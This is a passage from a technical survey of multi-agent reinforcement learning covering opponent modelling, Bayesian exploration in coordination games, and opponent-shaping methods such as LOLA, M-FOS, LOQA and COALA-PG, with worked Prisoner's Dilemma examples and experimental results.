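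A small chance of grim trigger matters even when the focal agent thinks tit-for-tat is far more likely. If the co-player defects in round 2, the focal agent still doesn't know whether it faces tit-for-tat or grim trigger, so it has to cooperate again in round 3 to resume cooperation with tit-for-tat. Against grim trigger, this extra round of cooperation lowers the total to 12.3. With the probability of always cooperate kept at 0.1 and the other 0.9 divided between tit-for-tat and grim trigger, the probe's average value falls below 30 once grim trigger has a probability of about 0.07.

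Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to Explore your Opponent's Strategy (almost) Optimally*, built this kind of calculation into a learning agent. Their agent maintains a "mixed opponent model", a probability distribution over models consistent with the co-player's past behaviour. It looks ahead from each available action and evaluates how much the action contributes in the long run to expected utility and to knowledge of the co-player's strategy. The algorithm returns an almost optimal exploration strategy for a given distribution. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent did better than agents that explored in other ways.

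*Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1997) reports earlier experiments with the same game, in which a model-based agent outperformed both non-adaptive and reinforcement-learning agents. Adding exploration significantly improved the model-based agent's results. The probe calculation suggests one reason lookahead helps. An agent that explores by occasional random moves defects as readily against an opponent that is probably playing grim trigger as against one that is probably playing tit-for-tat, whereas an agent that looks ahead can compare the losses from defecting in the two cases.

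### Averaging rollouts

When there are too many positions for exact computation, the focal agent can estimate a policy's value from rollouts:

1. Draw one candidate at random, according to the weights, and keep it for the whole rollout.
2. Run the policy against it for H steps, drawing every chance event from its probability.
3. Add up the discounted rewards.
4. Repeat this N times and take the average.

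This method needs only a simulator that can produce the co-player's next action, so it also works with neural networks and other models whose states are impractical to list. It evaluates one policy at a time, and the focal agent has to supply the policies to compare.

The average typically differs from the true value by about the standard deviation of the rollout totals divided by the square root of N, so halving this error takes four times as many rollouts. Suppose the focal agent uses rollouts to compare the probe with constant cooperation, and the candidates are again tit-for-tat and always cooperate. At p = 0.9, the standard deviation of the probe's total is 5.67 and its advantage is 1.19, so reducing the typical error to half of the advantage takes about 90 rollouts. At p = 0.95, the advantage is only about 0.25, and reducing the error to half of that takes more than 1,100 rollouts.

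In this example, both candidates and the policy are deterministic, so the focal agent can avoid the sampling error by running one rollout against each candidate and weighting the two totals by p and 1 − p. More generally, it can fix the number of rollouts per candidate in advance, so that only the randomness within each pairing contributes to the error.

The other error comes from stopping after H steps. If no reward is negative, the estimate is too low by at most

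γ^H · r_max / (1 − γ),

where r_max is the largest possible reward. In the running example r_max is 5, and for H = 50 the bound is 0.9⁵⁰ × 50, or about 0.26. That is small enough to distinguish constant cooperation with tit-for-tat, at 30, from a single defection followed by renewed cooperation, at 29.3. With H = 20 the bound is 6.1, and with H = 10 it is 17.4. Patience makes the problem much worse. At γ = 0.99, the bound for 50 steps is about 300, and the focal agent needs roughly 750 steps to bring it down to 0.26.

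More rollouts don't reduce this error, because they all stop at the same point. The cut-off also favours defection near the end of a rollout, since the co-player's retaliation falls outside it. This is why the best move with one round left in the value-iteration table was to defect. A focal agent can reduce the effect of the cut-off by adding an estimate of the value of later rounds to each rollout, or by replanning every round and carrying out only the first move of each plan.

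### When the game is unknown too

So far, the focal agent has known the rewards and the rules by which the environment changes. In *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2003), the agent has to learn both. It knows which states, actions and other agents exist, and it can observe every agent's actions and rewards. The value of an action includes its immediate reward, what it reveals about the environment and the co-player's strategy, and its influence on the co-player's later behaviour. Earlier single-agent Bayesian methods include only the reward and the information about the environment.

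The agent's belief state β has four parts: a distribution P_M over possible games, a distribution P_S over the co-player's possible strategies, the current state s, and a summary h of whatever history those strategies depend on. After each step, the agent updates both distributions by Bayes' rule:

P_M′(m) ∝ Pr(s′, r | s, a, b, m) · P_M(m)

P_S′(σ) ∝ σ(b | s, h) · P_S(σ).

The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. Here m is a possible game, r the observed rewards and s′ the next state. To keep the updates simple, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier represent beliefs about transitions and rewards by counters like those of fictitious play. The value of an action is then

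Q(a, β) = Σ Pr(b | β) · Pr(s′ | a, b, β) · Pr(r | a, b, β) · [r + γ · V(β′)],

V(β) = max over a of Q(a, β),

where the sum runs over all combinations of b, s′ and r. The updated belief state β′ contains everything the agent has learned from the step, and also the new history through which its action may influence the co-player. An agent that could solve these equations would need no rule telling it when to explore, because it would try an unfamiliar action exactly when the expected benefit exceeded the cost.

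This optimality depends on the agent's beliefs. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier acknowledge that a poor prior or unlucky early observations can lead the agent to a policy that is suboptimal in the real game. They accept this risk because an agent that keeps exploring until it finds the best outcome may incur enormous losses along the way.

### Two approximations

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier call an exact solution generally infeasible and propose two substitutes. The one-step lookahead method, BOL, considers every belief state that could follow the next action. If there are A combinations of the agents' actions, R possible rewards and S states, at most A · R · S belief states can follow. The method values each of them with the formula

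V_m(β) = max over a of Σ P_M(m) · P_S(σ) · Q(a, s | m, σ),

where the sum runs over the games m and strategies σ, and Q(a, s | m, σ) is the value of action a when the agent knows both.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier describe V_m as a crude measure, and the probe example shows one way it can fail. Each Q(a, s | m, σ) assumes that the focal agent plays optimally against σ from the next round on, which it can do only if it knows which σ it faces. At p = 0.9, the formula therefore gives cooperation a value of 31.62, compared with 31.19 for the probe. The agent cooperates, learns nothing, and repeats the same calculation in the next round, so it never probes and earns 30. The same happens for every p between 0.74 and 0.963. Looking further ahead reduces the problem but requires more computation.

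The other method, BVPI, estimates the value of perfect information. It adapts a single-agent technique from Dearden, Friedman and Andre's *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, which defines the value of information as the expected improvement in future decisions that exploration brings. Learning an action's true value q brings no gain unless it changes the decision. If the action currently looks best, the gain is the amount by which q falls below the second-best action's estimated value. For any other action, the gain is the amount by which q exceeds the best action's estimated value.

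The agent draws a few possible games from P_M, solves each one, and averages each action's values across them. It then adds the action's average gain as a bonus and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the familiar action is worth 20 in all five sampled games, while an untried action is worth 0 in four of them and 80 in the fifth. The untried action averages 16. It gains 60 over the familiar action in one game out of five, so its bonus is 12 and its total is 28, and the agent tries it. If the untried action were worth 16 in every sampled game, it would have no bonus and the agent would stay with the familiar action.

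BVPI overstates the benefit of exploring, because a single trial does not reveal an action's exact value. It also samples only the games and solves each one against the whole distribution over co-player strategies, so the exploration bonus reflects uncertainty about the game but not about the co-player.

### Results in coordination games

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested both methods in games where the two agents always receive the same reward. In the penalty game, the average rewards are as follows, where k is a negative number.

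| | Co-player plays b0 | Co-player plays b1 | Co-player plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal agent plays a0 | 10 | 0 | k |
| Focal agent plays a1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Focal agent plays a2 | k | 0 | 10 |

The agents can earn 10 in two ways, but they incur the penalty k if they aim for different ones. If k is −20 and the co-player seems equally likely to take any action, a0 and a2 each have an expected reward of −3.3, while a1 has one of 0.67. Agents that follow such estimates can easily settle for a reward of 2.

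The experiments compared the Bayesian agents with three algorithms that steer exploration towards the best outcome and with WoLF-PHC, a general-purpose learning algorithm that does not model its co-player. In every run, two agents of the same type played each other. The measure of performance was the discounted reward accumulated during learning, averaged over 30 runs.

With k = −20, the three steering algorithms found an optimal outcome in nearly every run, but they accumulated much less reward than either Bayesian method because they incurred many penalties along the way. At γ = 0.95, BVPI reached an optimal outcome in 25 of the 30 runs. BOL reached one in 14 runs and got a payoff of 2 in the other 16. WoLF-PHC always reached an optimal outcome, and at γ = 0.75 it also accumulated more reward than BVPI, so explicit Bayesian reasoning was not always better, even in a game designed to penalize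 exploration.

With k = −100, the Bayesian methods did much better than all four competitors, and better still when the prior restricted the rewards to a realistic range. With that prior, BOL and BVPI settled for the reward of 2 instead of the best outcome in 22 and 23 of the 30 runs respectively, but they earned more than without it because the penalty was so heavy.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier also ran BVPI and WoLF-PHC in two games with several states. In Chain World, the agents earn 10 if they jointly choose action a in five successive states. At any point they can instead collect 2 by jointly choosing b, which returns them to the start. Each agent's action has the opposite effect 10 per cent of the time. BVPI found the optimal policy in 7 of 30 runs at γ = 0.99 and in 3 at γ = 0.75. WoLF-PHC rarely reached the last state, although it found the optimal policy in 2 runs at γ = 0.75.

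In Opt In or Out, the first agent chooses between a safe reward of 6 and a coordination problem that gives 10 if the agents' actions match and −10 if they don't. When each action is reversed with probability 0.05, agents that coordinate perfectly average 8.1 in the coordination problem, which is clearly better than 6. At γ = 0.99, BVPI learned the optimal policy in 18 of 30 runs and WoLF-PHC in 1. At γ = 0.75, BVPI learned it in 15 runs and WoLF-PHC in 17. When the probability of reversal rises to about 0.11, the average falls to 6.1 and the two options are almost equally good. WoLF-PHC then always took the safe reward, while BVPI chose the coordination problem in 10 runs at γ = 0.99 and 13 at γ = 0.75.

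The extra computation took little time in these small games. BOL took up to 25 times as long as BVPI to choose an action in the repeated games, but this was only half a millisecond. In the games with several states, BVPI took about 0.15 milliseconds per choice, 8 times as long as WoLF-PHC in Chain World and 24 times as long in Opt In or Out.

The experiments did not test the fourth component of an action's value, its influence on the co-player. All the Bayesian agents modelled their co-players by fictitious play, which assumes that co-players do not react to the agent's actions. The real co-players were learners whose behaviour depended on what they had seen. Suppose that in the penalty game with k = −20, the co-player knows the rewards, uses fictitious play itself and starts with a count of 1 for each of the focal agent's actions. It begins with b1. If the focal agent plays a0 twice, earning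 nothing, the co-player's best reply becomes b0, and both agents can earn 10 in every later round. At γ = 0.95, the focal agent's discounted total is then 180.5, compared with 40 if it earns 2 in every round from the start. A focal agent that models its co-player only by action frequencies cannot predict this switch.

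## Predicting and steering what another agent learns

To predict the switch in the penalty game, the focal agent needs a model of the co-player's learning rule. It can then work out how each of its policies would affect the co-player's next policy, and choose its behaviour partly for that effect. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the co-player gains from it. The usual starting point is a naive learner, which improves its own reward while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

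### Looking one learning step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the method that began this line of research. Let θ₁ be the list of numbers that fixes the focal agent's policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and let θ₂ be the same for the co-player. The agents' expected discounted utilities are V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂). The symbol ∇₁ stands for the slopes of a quantity with respect to each number in θ₁, and ∇₂ for those with respect to each number in θ₂. The derivation has three steps.

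1. Predict the co-player's next update. A naive learner moves its parameters in the direction that raises its own utility fastest, with step size η (eta):

   Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

2. Substitute the prediction into the focal agent's own utility. If the step is small, then

   V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

3. Differentiate with respect to θ₁, bearing in mind that Δθ₂ also depends on θ₁. The focal agent then changes its parameters by

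   δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here δ is the focal agent's step size, and δ · ∇₁V₁ is the update a naive learner would make. The slopes ∇₂V₁ measure how much the focal agent would gain from a change in each of the co-player's parameters. Each entry in the table of second derivatives ∇₁∇₂V₂ is the effect of one of the focal agent's parameters on one component of the co-player's next step. The ᵀ means the agent multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The added term is large when the focal agent can influence the co-player's learning and benefits from doing so.

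The slopes ∇₂V₁ also depend on θ₁, but Foerster and colleagues ignore this when differentiating because they are interested in the direction of the co-player's learning.

Without the third step, prediction would not shape what the other agent learns. Foerster and colleagues contrast LOLA with an earlier method by Zhang and Lesser, in which an agent predicts the other's updated policy and learns a best response to it, but does not try to influence the update.

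### A small example

Suppose player 1 chooses a number x and receives y − x²/2, while player 2 chooses y and receives −(y − x)²/2. Player 1 wants y to be high but, for any given y, prefers x to be close to 0. Player 2 wants y to match x and learns by gradient steps of size η, so each step changes y by η(x − y).

If player 1 ignores this reaction, the slope of its payoff is −x. It chooses x = 0, y follows to 0, and the payoff is 0. If it looks one step ahead, it maximises

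y + η(x − y) − x²/2,

which has the slope η − x. The LOLA formula gives the same result, since ∇₂V₁ and ∇₁∇₂V₂ are both 1 in this game. Player 1 therefore chooses x = η.

With full foresight, player 1 knows that y will eventually equal x, so it maximises x − x²/2, which gives x = 1. The table also includes predictions two and three steps ahead.

| Player 1's prediction | Choice of x | Payoff once y has caught up |
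|---|---|---|
| y does not react | 0 | 0 |
| One step, η = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Two steps, η = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.469 |
| Three steps, η = 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.492 |
| y catches up completely | 1 | 0.5 |
| One step, η = 2 | 2 | 0 |

By looking one step ahead, player 1 already gets three quarters of the possible gain. But if it assumes η = 2 and the co-player learns in smaller steps, it gives up payoff for a reaction that never comes and loses the entire gain. If it assumes η = 3, it ends up at −1.5, which is worse than ignoring the reaction. In this game an agent can lose any amount by overestimating its influence, whereas underestimating it only means missing out on a benefit.

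Full foresight maximises the long-run payoff, but a focal agent that discounts the future also gives weight to the rounds in which y is still adjusting. With γ = 0.9, a true step size of 0.5 and y starting at 0, the best constant choice is x = 0.82. It earns a discounted total of 3.35, compared with 3.18 for x = 1 and 2.84 for x = 0.5.

### Why LOLA agents learn to reciprocate

The same calculation explains what LOLA does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are those of the running example, without discounting. The focal agent cooperates with probability p after the co-player cooperates and with probability q after the co-player defects. The co-player cooperates with probability c in every round. All three probabilities start at 0.5.

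The focal agent's immediate payoff has a slope of −0.75 in both p and q, so a naive learner lowers both and drifts towards constant defection. The co-player's payoff has a slope of −1.5 in c, so the co-player also drifts towards defection.

A LOLA agent adds the effect on the co-player's learning. A rise in c is worth 3.5 per unit to the focal agent. Raising p increases the co-player's slope by 3 per unit, because cooperation now pays the co-player better, and raising q reduces it by 4. The focal agent's total slopes are

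−0.75 + 10.5η for p, and −0.75 − 14η for q.

When η is above about 0.07, the agent raises p and lowers q, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. Against full tit-for-tat, the co-player's slope at c = 0.5 is +2, so the co-player learns to cooperate.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a version of the game where each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Both agents could remember one round. The table gives average rewards per round, weighted by the discount factor, when the agents computed their slopes exactly.

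| Agent A | Agent B | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

Second-order LOLA predicts that the co-player will also make a LOLA update. It earned less against a LOLA agent than ordinary LOLA did, so Foerster and colleagues saw no incentive for agents to predict each other at ever higher orders. But they tested only gradient-based exploitation and left open whether a wider search could find a way to exploit LOLA.

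In a separate set of 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents acted as tit-for-tat would 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 21 per cent for pairs of naive learners. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, LOLA agents settled on the equilibrium of playing each side half the time, while the naive learners' strategies did not converge.

These agents had access to the co-player's parameters and could calculate both utilities exactly. When they had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, the average reward of two LOLA agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from −1.06 to −1.17. Foerster and colleagues then used the Coin Game, a grid world in which each agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up and loses 2 points for each coin of its own colour that the other agent picks up. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately. About 80 per cent of the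 coins that LOLA agents picked up were of their own colour, and this fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer the co-player's parameters from its actions.

Much of the later work tried to remove LOLA's restrictions. LOLA anticipates only one small learning step by the co-player, requires the co-player's rewards and a guess at its learning rule, and uses second derivatives that are hard to estimate from samples. When two LOLA agents play each other, each also wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner.

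### Treating a whole learning run as one episode

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, replaced the learning formula with trial and error on a larger scale. Their method, M-FOS, turns the co-player's entire learning process into a game of its own, the meta-game. One move in the meta-game is the choice of a policy for the next episode, and the reward for that move is everything the focal agent earns in the episode. Training works as follows:

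1. Both agents start with fresh policies.
2. They play an episode, after which the co-player updates its policy by its own learning rule.
3. A neural network, the meta-policy, takes in both agents' current policies and returns the focal agent's next one.
4. After a set number of episodes (100 in the matrix games), an optimiser adjusts the network to increase the total reward, and the process starts again with a new co-player.

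M-FOS assumes that co-players keep the same learning rule from one run to the next, but it does not require knowing the rule or differentiating through it. However, the focal agent must be able to restart and retrain the co-player many times. In most applications, the co-player would therefore have to be simulated, and the result would be only as good as the simulation.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used for LOLA, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which got −2.14. LOLA got −1.30 against a naive learner, even with a perfect model of the learner's next step. Against a LOLA agent, M-FOS got −0.73 and LOLA got −2.09, but M-FOS's advantage depended on the optimiser. Lu and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm and PPO and reported the better result. With PPO, the two agents were almost even, at −1.03 and −1.02.

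The naive learner scored −2.14, less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between harsher policies and outright defection. Because the learner changed its policy only a little after each episode, it was always responding to a policy that M-FOS had already abandoned.

A longer horizon did not help in every game. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other. A driver who goes straight gains a little if the other swerves, but both lose 100 if neither swerves. LOLA agents started going straight after a single update, so M-FOS had to swerve, and it earned −0.94 while LOLA earned 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its initial policy, so that it could influence LOLA from the first episode, M-FOS earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5.

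### Extortion

M-FOS played against a co-player that always found the best response to M-FOS's next policy, so it could not profit from the co-player learning slowly. It still earned −0.71 per round, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, by approximating a strategy that Press and Dyson discovered in 2012.

An extortion strategy ties the two agents' average rewards together so that the extortioner always gains more than the other agent, while the other agent still does best by cooperating. In the running example, where mutual defection gives 1, an extortioner might enforce the rule

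(own reward − 1) = 3 × (co-player's reward − 1).

It can do so, without discounting, by choosing its probability of cooperation according to the previous round:

| Previous round | Extortioner's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Extortioner cooperated, co-player defected | 1/2 |
| Extortioner defected, co-player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the co-player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. It earns 3.73 per round, and the co-player earns 1.91. If the co-player always defects, both end up earning 1 per round. A co-player that cares only about its own reward therefore learns to cooperate on unfair terms.

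The victim of extortion does better than it would under mutual defection, so it has no reason to change its policy even after it has finished learning. But the naive learner that faced M-FOS in Lu and colleagues' experiment could have improved its result at any time by defecting throughout.

### Memory within and across episodes

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, simplified M-FOS to handle longer and more complicated games. M-FOS uses one network to play the game and another to steer the learning, whereas their method, Shaper, uses a single recurrent network, which carries information forward in an internal memory. Shaper keeps this memory from one episode to the next and clears it only when a new co-player starts learning from scratch. It therefore covers both the co-player's moves in the current episode and the changes in its policy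 over many episodes. They trained the network by evolution strategies, which try random variations of its weights and move towards those that earn more reward over the whole learning run.

They tested Shaper against naive learners in a finite Prisoner's Dilemma and in "IPD in the Matrix", where agents walk around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When two agents interact, the coins each agent holds determine its probability of cooperating. The table gives the reward per round for the first game and per episode for the second, with the shaping agent's reward listed first.

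| Shaping agent | Prisoner's Dilemma | IPD in the Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| M-FOS, trained by evolution strategies in the grid world | −0.6, −2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| None (two naive learners) | −2.0, −2.0 | 5.6, 5.6 |

Shaping made the co-player worse off in the first game and almost four times better off in the second. In the grid world, Shaper picked up nearly all the coins early in the learning run, especially the "defect" ones. This left the co-player with "cooperate" coins, which earned it some reward, and it learned to prefer them. A shaping agent looks for whatever change in the co-player raises its own reward, and whether the co-player also benefits depends on the game.

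Khan and colleagues also tested whether Shaper needed memory across episodes. They had the co-player stop learning after two episodes, after which the best course is to stop influencing it and exploit its final policy. Shaper earned −0.8 per round. When its memory was cleared after every episode, it failed to adapt to the change and earned −1.25.

Their results also cast doubt on the Coin Game as a test of shaping. A trained agent could grab all the coins before a beginner reached any, so the beginner never got the rewards it needed to learn. An agent that chose its moves using only the current board did about as well as Shaper, with 5.4 points per episode to Shaper's 4.6, because the positions of agents and coins often reveal who has just taken which coin. High scores against new learners in this game are therefore weak evidence of long-term steering. This includes M-FOS's 44 points to PPO's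 −25 in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

### Co-players that act on their action values

M-FOS and Shaper have to observe many complete learning runs. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoid this by making an assumption about the result of learning instead of its course. They assume that the co-player has a Q-value, Q₂(s, b), for each action b in state s and that it chooses better actions more often:

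σ(b | s) = exp(Q₂(s, b)) / Σ exp(Q₂(s, b′)), summed over all its actions b′.

The co-player's action values depend on how the focal agent will respond, so they change when the focal agent changes its policy. The formula then predicts the co-player's new behaviour without simulating the learning in between.

In the running example with γ = 0.9, the first round looks like this to a co-player that expects to play optimally afterwards:

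| Focal agent's policy | Co-player's value of cooperating | Co-player's value of defecting | Predicted probability of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 48 | 50 | 0.12 |
| Always defect | 9 | 10 | 0.27 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 29.3 | 0.67 |

A LOQA agent estimates the co-player's action values from sampled play. If an action turns out better for the agent than expected, the agent makes that action more probable, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and also changes its policy to raise the predicted probability of what the co-player did. The calculation needs no second derivatives.

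LOQA agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game on a 3×3 grid, they earned an average of 0.3 with each other, compared with 0.35 for full cooperation, and −0.05 against an agent that always defects. POLA, an improved version of LOLA, did about as well against the defector, at −0.03, but took 8 hours to train, compared with 2 for LOQA. Aghajohari and colleagues also tested larger grids, using a demanding standard that required agents to cooperate with each other and resist a constant defector. All LOQA runs met it on grids up to 6×6, and all but one met it at 7×7, while no POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid larger than 3×3.

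Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a simple correction of standard reinforcement learning. They assume that each agent learns to maximise its own utility and that the co-player chooses actions in proportion to exp(β · Q₂), where β sets how strongly it favours the better ones. An action's advantage is the amount by which its value exceeds the average value of the situation. Ordinary policy-gradient methods make actions with positive advantages more likely. Duque and colleagues replace the focal agent's advantage A₁(t) at step t with

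A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · S(t) · A₂(t),

where A₂(t) is the co-player's advantage and S(t) = γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + … is the sum of the focal agent's own past advantages, with recent ones counting most.

Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and the focal agent's last two advantages were 1 and then 2, so S(t) = 2.61. An action with an advantage of −1 for the focal agent and 2 for the co-player then gets a corrected advantage of −1 + 0.9 × 2.61 × 2 = 3.7, so the focal agent becomes more likely to take it. If the past advantages had been −1 and −2, the corrected advantage would be −5.7. The focal agent learns to help a co-player when its own past advantages were positive and to harm one when they were negative.

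Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA's updates have essentially this form, and that LOLA's do too under a condition on how the policies are parametrised. They also proved that the added term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. This keeps the method from disturbing a stable cooperative outcome. But constant mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term does nothing to move two agents out of it.

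One test was a negotiation game in which two agents each bid from 0 to 5 on every item, and each receives a share roughly proportional to its bid. Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. With one item of each kind, the agents earn 3 each if both bid 5 for everything, and 4.33 each if both bid 5 for the item they value more and 1 for the other. PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always bid high.

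The largest test was Commons Harvest, a game in which seven agents gather apples that stop growing back if too many are eaten. Five copies of the trained agent played with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an exploiter trained as a benchmark scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, and the best of the other methods scored 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may score lower.

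LOQA and Advantage Alignment agents learned alongside others that used the same method, and the evaluations then paired their final policies with others that had also stopped learning. The experiments therefore show that these methods produce good reciprocal policies, but not that such an agent could steer a different kind of learner. Aghajohari and colleagues say that LOQA cannot shape a co-player that does not use action values to choose its actions.

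*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of Advantage Alignment for more than two agents, which adds one correction term for each co-player. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models.

### Assigning credit for what the co-player learns

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) again treats a learning run as one long episode. It assumes that the co-players' learning rules stay constant, but the focal agent does not need to know those rules or the co-players' parameters. The paper's method, COALA-PG, uses one network with memory that spans many episodes, as Shaper does, but differs in how it assigns credit to actions for later rewards.

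Learning agents usually play a batch of B games in parallel and update their policy once from all of them. An action in one game thus has a small effect on the update, but the update then affects every game in the batch. COALA-PG accordingly credits an action with

(1/B) × [the remaining rewards of the current episode in the same game + the rewards of all later episodes in all B games].

Suppose an agent plays 100 parallel games. Defecting in one game earns it 2 extra points in the current episode but makes the co-player slightly less cooperative, which loses the agent 0.03 points in the later episodes of each game. If the agent counts only the game in which it defected, it calculates a gain of 1.97. The total over all games is 2 − 3 = −1, so the COALA-PG credit is −0.01 and the agent learns not to defect. Because each signal is tiny, the method adds up the signals from all the games instead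 of averaging them.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true slope on average. They found that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode, which obscures the effect on the co-player's learning.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

A shaping agent maximises its own reward, which often leads to extortion or worse against a naive learner. But pairs of LOLA or M-FOS agents tended to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues explained this by studying agents with one round of memory in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they could compute the slopes exactly. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) summarises the explanation in three steps.

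1. Against naive learners, a learning-aware agent learns to extort. It does so even if it starts out defecting constantly, because it can observe that rewarding some cooperation makes the learner more cooperative.
2. When two extortioners train against each other, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and their extortion turns into cooperation.
3. In a population that contains both naive and learning-aware agents, the two pressures act together. The naive learners keep pulling the learning-aware agents away from mutual defection, while the other learning-aware agents push them from extortion towards cooperation.

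The extortion strategy from the running example shows why the second step works. If both agents use it, each one's gain over mutual defection must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so both agents earn 1 per round. But an agent that switches to constant cooperation earns 1.91, so each has an incentive to become more cooperative. Further training can then lead both towards mutual cooperation, where each earns 3.

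The naive learners were essential to cooperation. When Meulemans and colleagues trained only learning-aware agents together, the group could not escape mutual defection. Such agents update their policies only after a series of episodes, so none of them sees another learn during the series or can discover that rewarding cooperation would have changed the others. In the mixed population, constant mutual defection was no longer an equilibrium, and agents that started out constantly defecting learned to cooperate.

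This also explains the training schedule Lu and colleagues used to get M-FOS agents to cooperate. They first paired the agents with naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), training against naive learners commonly produces exploitation, while training M-FOS agents against each other produces reciprocity.

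LOLA combines the two pressures differently. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the real co-player's current policy. If it simulates only one or a few learning steps, the learner still resembles the co-player, which is itself trying to extort, so both pressures affect the agent and it learns to cooperate. If it simulates many steps, the learner moves far from the real co-player, and only the incentive to extort remains.

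Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by varying the number of look-ahead steps. Pairs of LOLA agents with a short look-ahead cooperated, while pairs with a long one earned little. One policy trained with 20 steps extorted a new naive learner into unfair cooperation, so the low rewards came from two extortioners facing each other rather than from agents that had simply learned to defect. Adding an ordinary naive update to the long look-ahead improved the results. Looking further ahead raised player 1's payoff in the quadratic example, where player 2 was a naive learner, but it lowered the payoffs of two LOLA agents because neither was naive.

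The account also held for recurrent networks that learned from sampled games. In a mixed population, agents trained with COALA-PG extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of partner they faced. With the M-FOS update or an update that ignored the parallel games, the same networks defected. COALA-PG agents also failed to cooperate when the naive learners were removed.

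In CleanUp-lite, the apple-picking game in which somebody has to clean the river, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more fairly with each other than agents trained by the other methods did. When paired with naive learners, they got the learners to do more of the cleaning. The learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because the river was cleaner and both sides zapped each other less.

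These experiments divided agents into naive learners, which update their policies quickly, and agents that observe and shape them. Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma without that division. They used sequence models that adapt to their partner within a single episode and can therefore be extorted themselves.

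## How hard it is to optimise against a known learner

Experiments with shaping methods show that one trained policy earns more than another, but not how close either comes to the best possible policy. This is easier to study if we assume the focal agent has a perfect simulator of the co-player: it knows both agents' rewards and the co-player's exact learning rule, so it can calculate the probability of each of the co-player's next moves after any history. How much can the focal agent then gain, and can it compute the policy that gains the most?

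Most research on this question assumes that two agents play the same one-state game for T rounds and that the focal agent tries to maximise its total undiscounted reward. The learner chooses between single actions, not between policies such as tit-for-tat. For each action i, the learner keeps a running total h_i(t) of what that action would have earned against the focal agent's moves in all rounds before t.

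### Two learning rules

Fictitious play, which appeared earlier as a way of modelling a co-player, is also a learning rule: play the action with the highest total. Multiplicative weights, which some papers call Hedge, is a gradual version of it. The learner plays action i with probability

y_i(t) = exp(η · h_i(t)) / Σ exp(η · h_j(t)), summed over all its actions j.

The learning rate η sets how strongly the learner favours actions with high totals. At η = 0 the learner always plays all actions equally often, and as η grows its rule approaches fictitious play.

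A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned in total by playing its best single action in every round, against the same moves by the focal agent. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so its average regret per round tends to zero. Multiplicative weights has this property if η shrinks at a suitable rate as the game gets longer, but fictitious play does not have it.

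### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, the focal agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise, and the equilibrium is worth 0 to both agents. Suppose the learner uses fictitious play and the focal agent has played heads once more than tails. The learner will play tails, so the focal agent also plays tails and wins. This evens the count, so the learner's totals for heads and tails are now tied.

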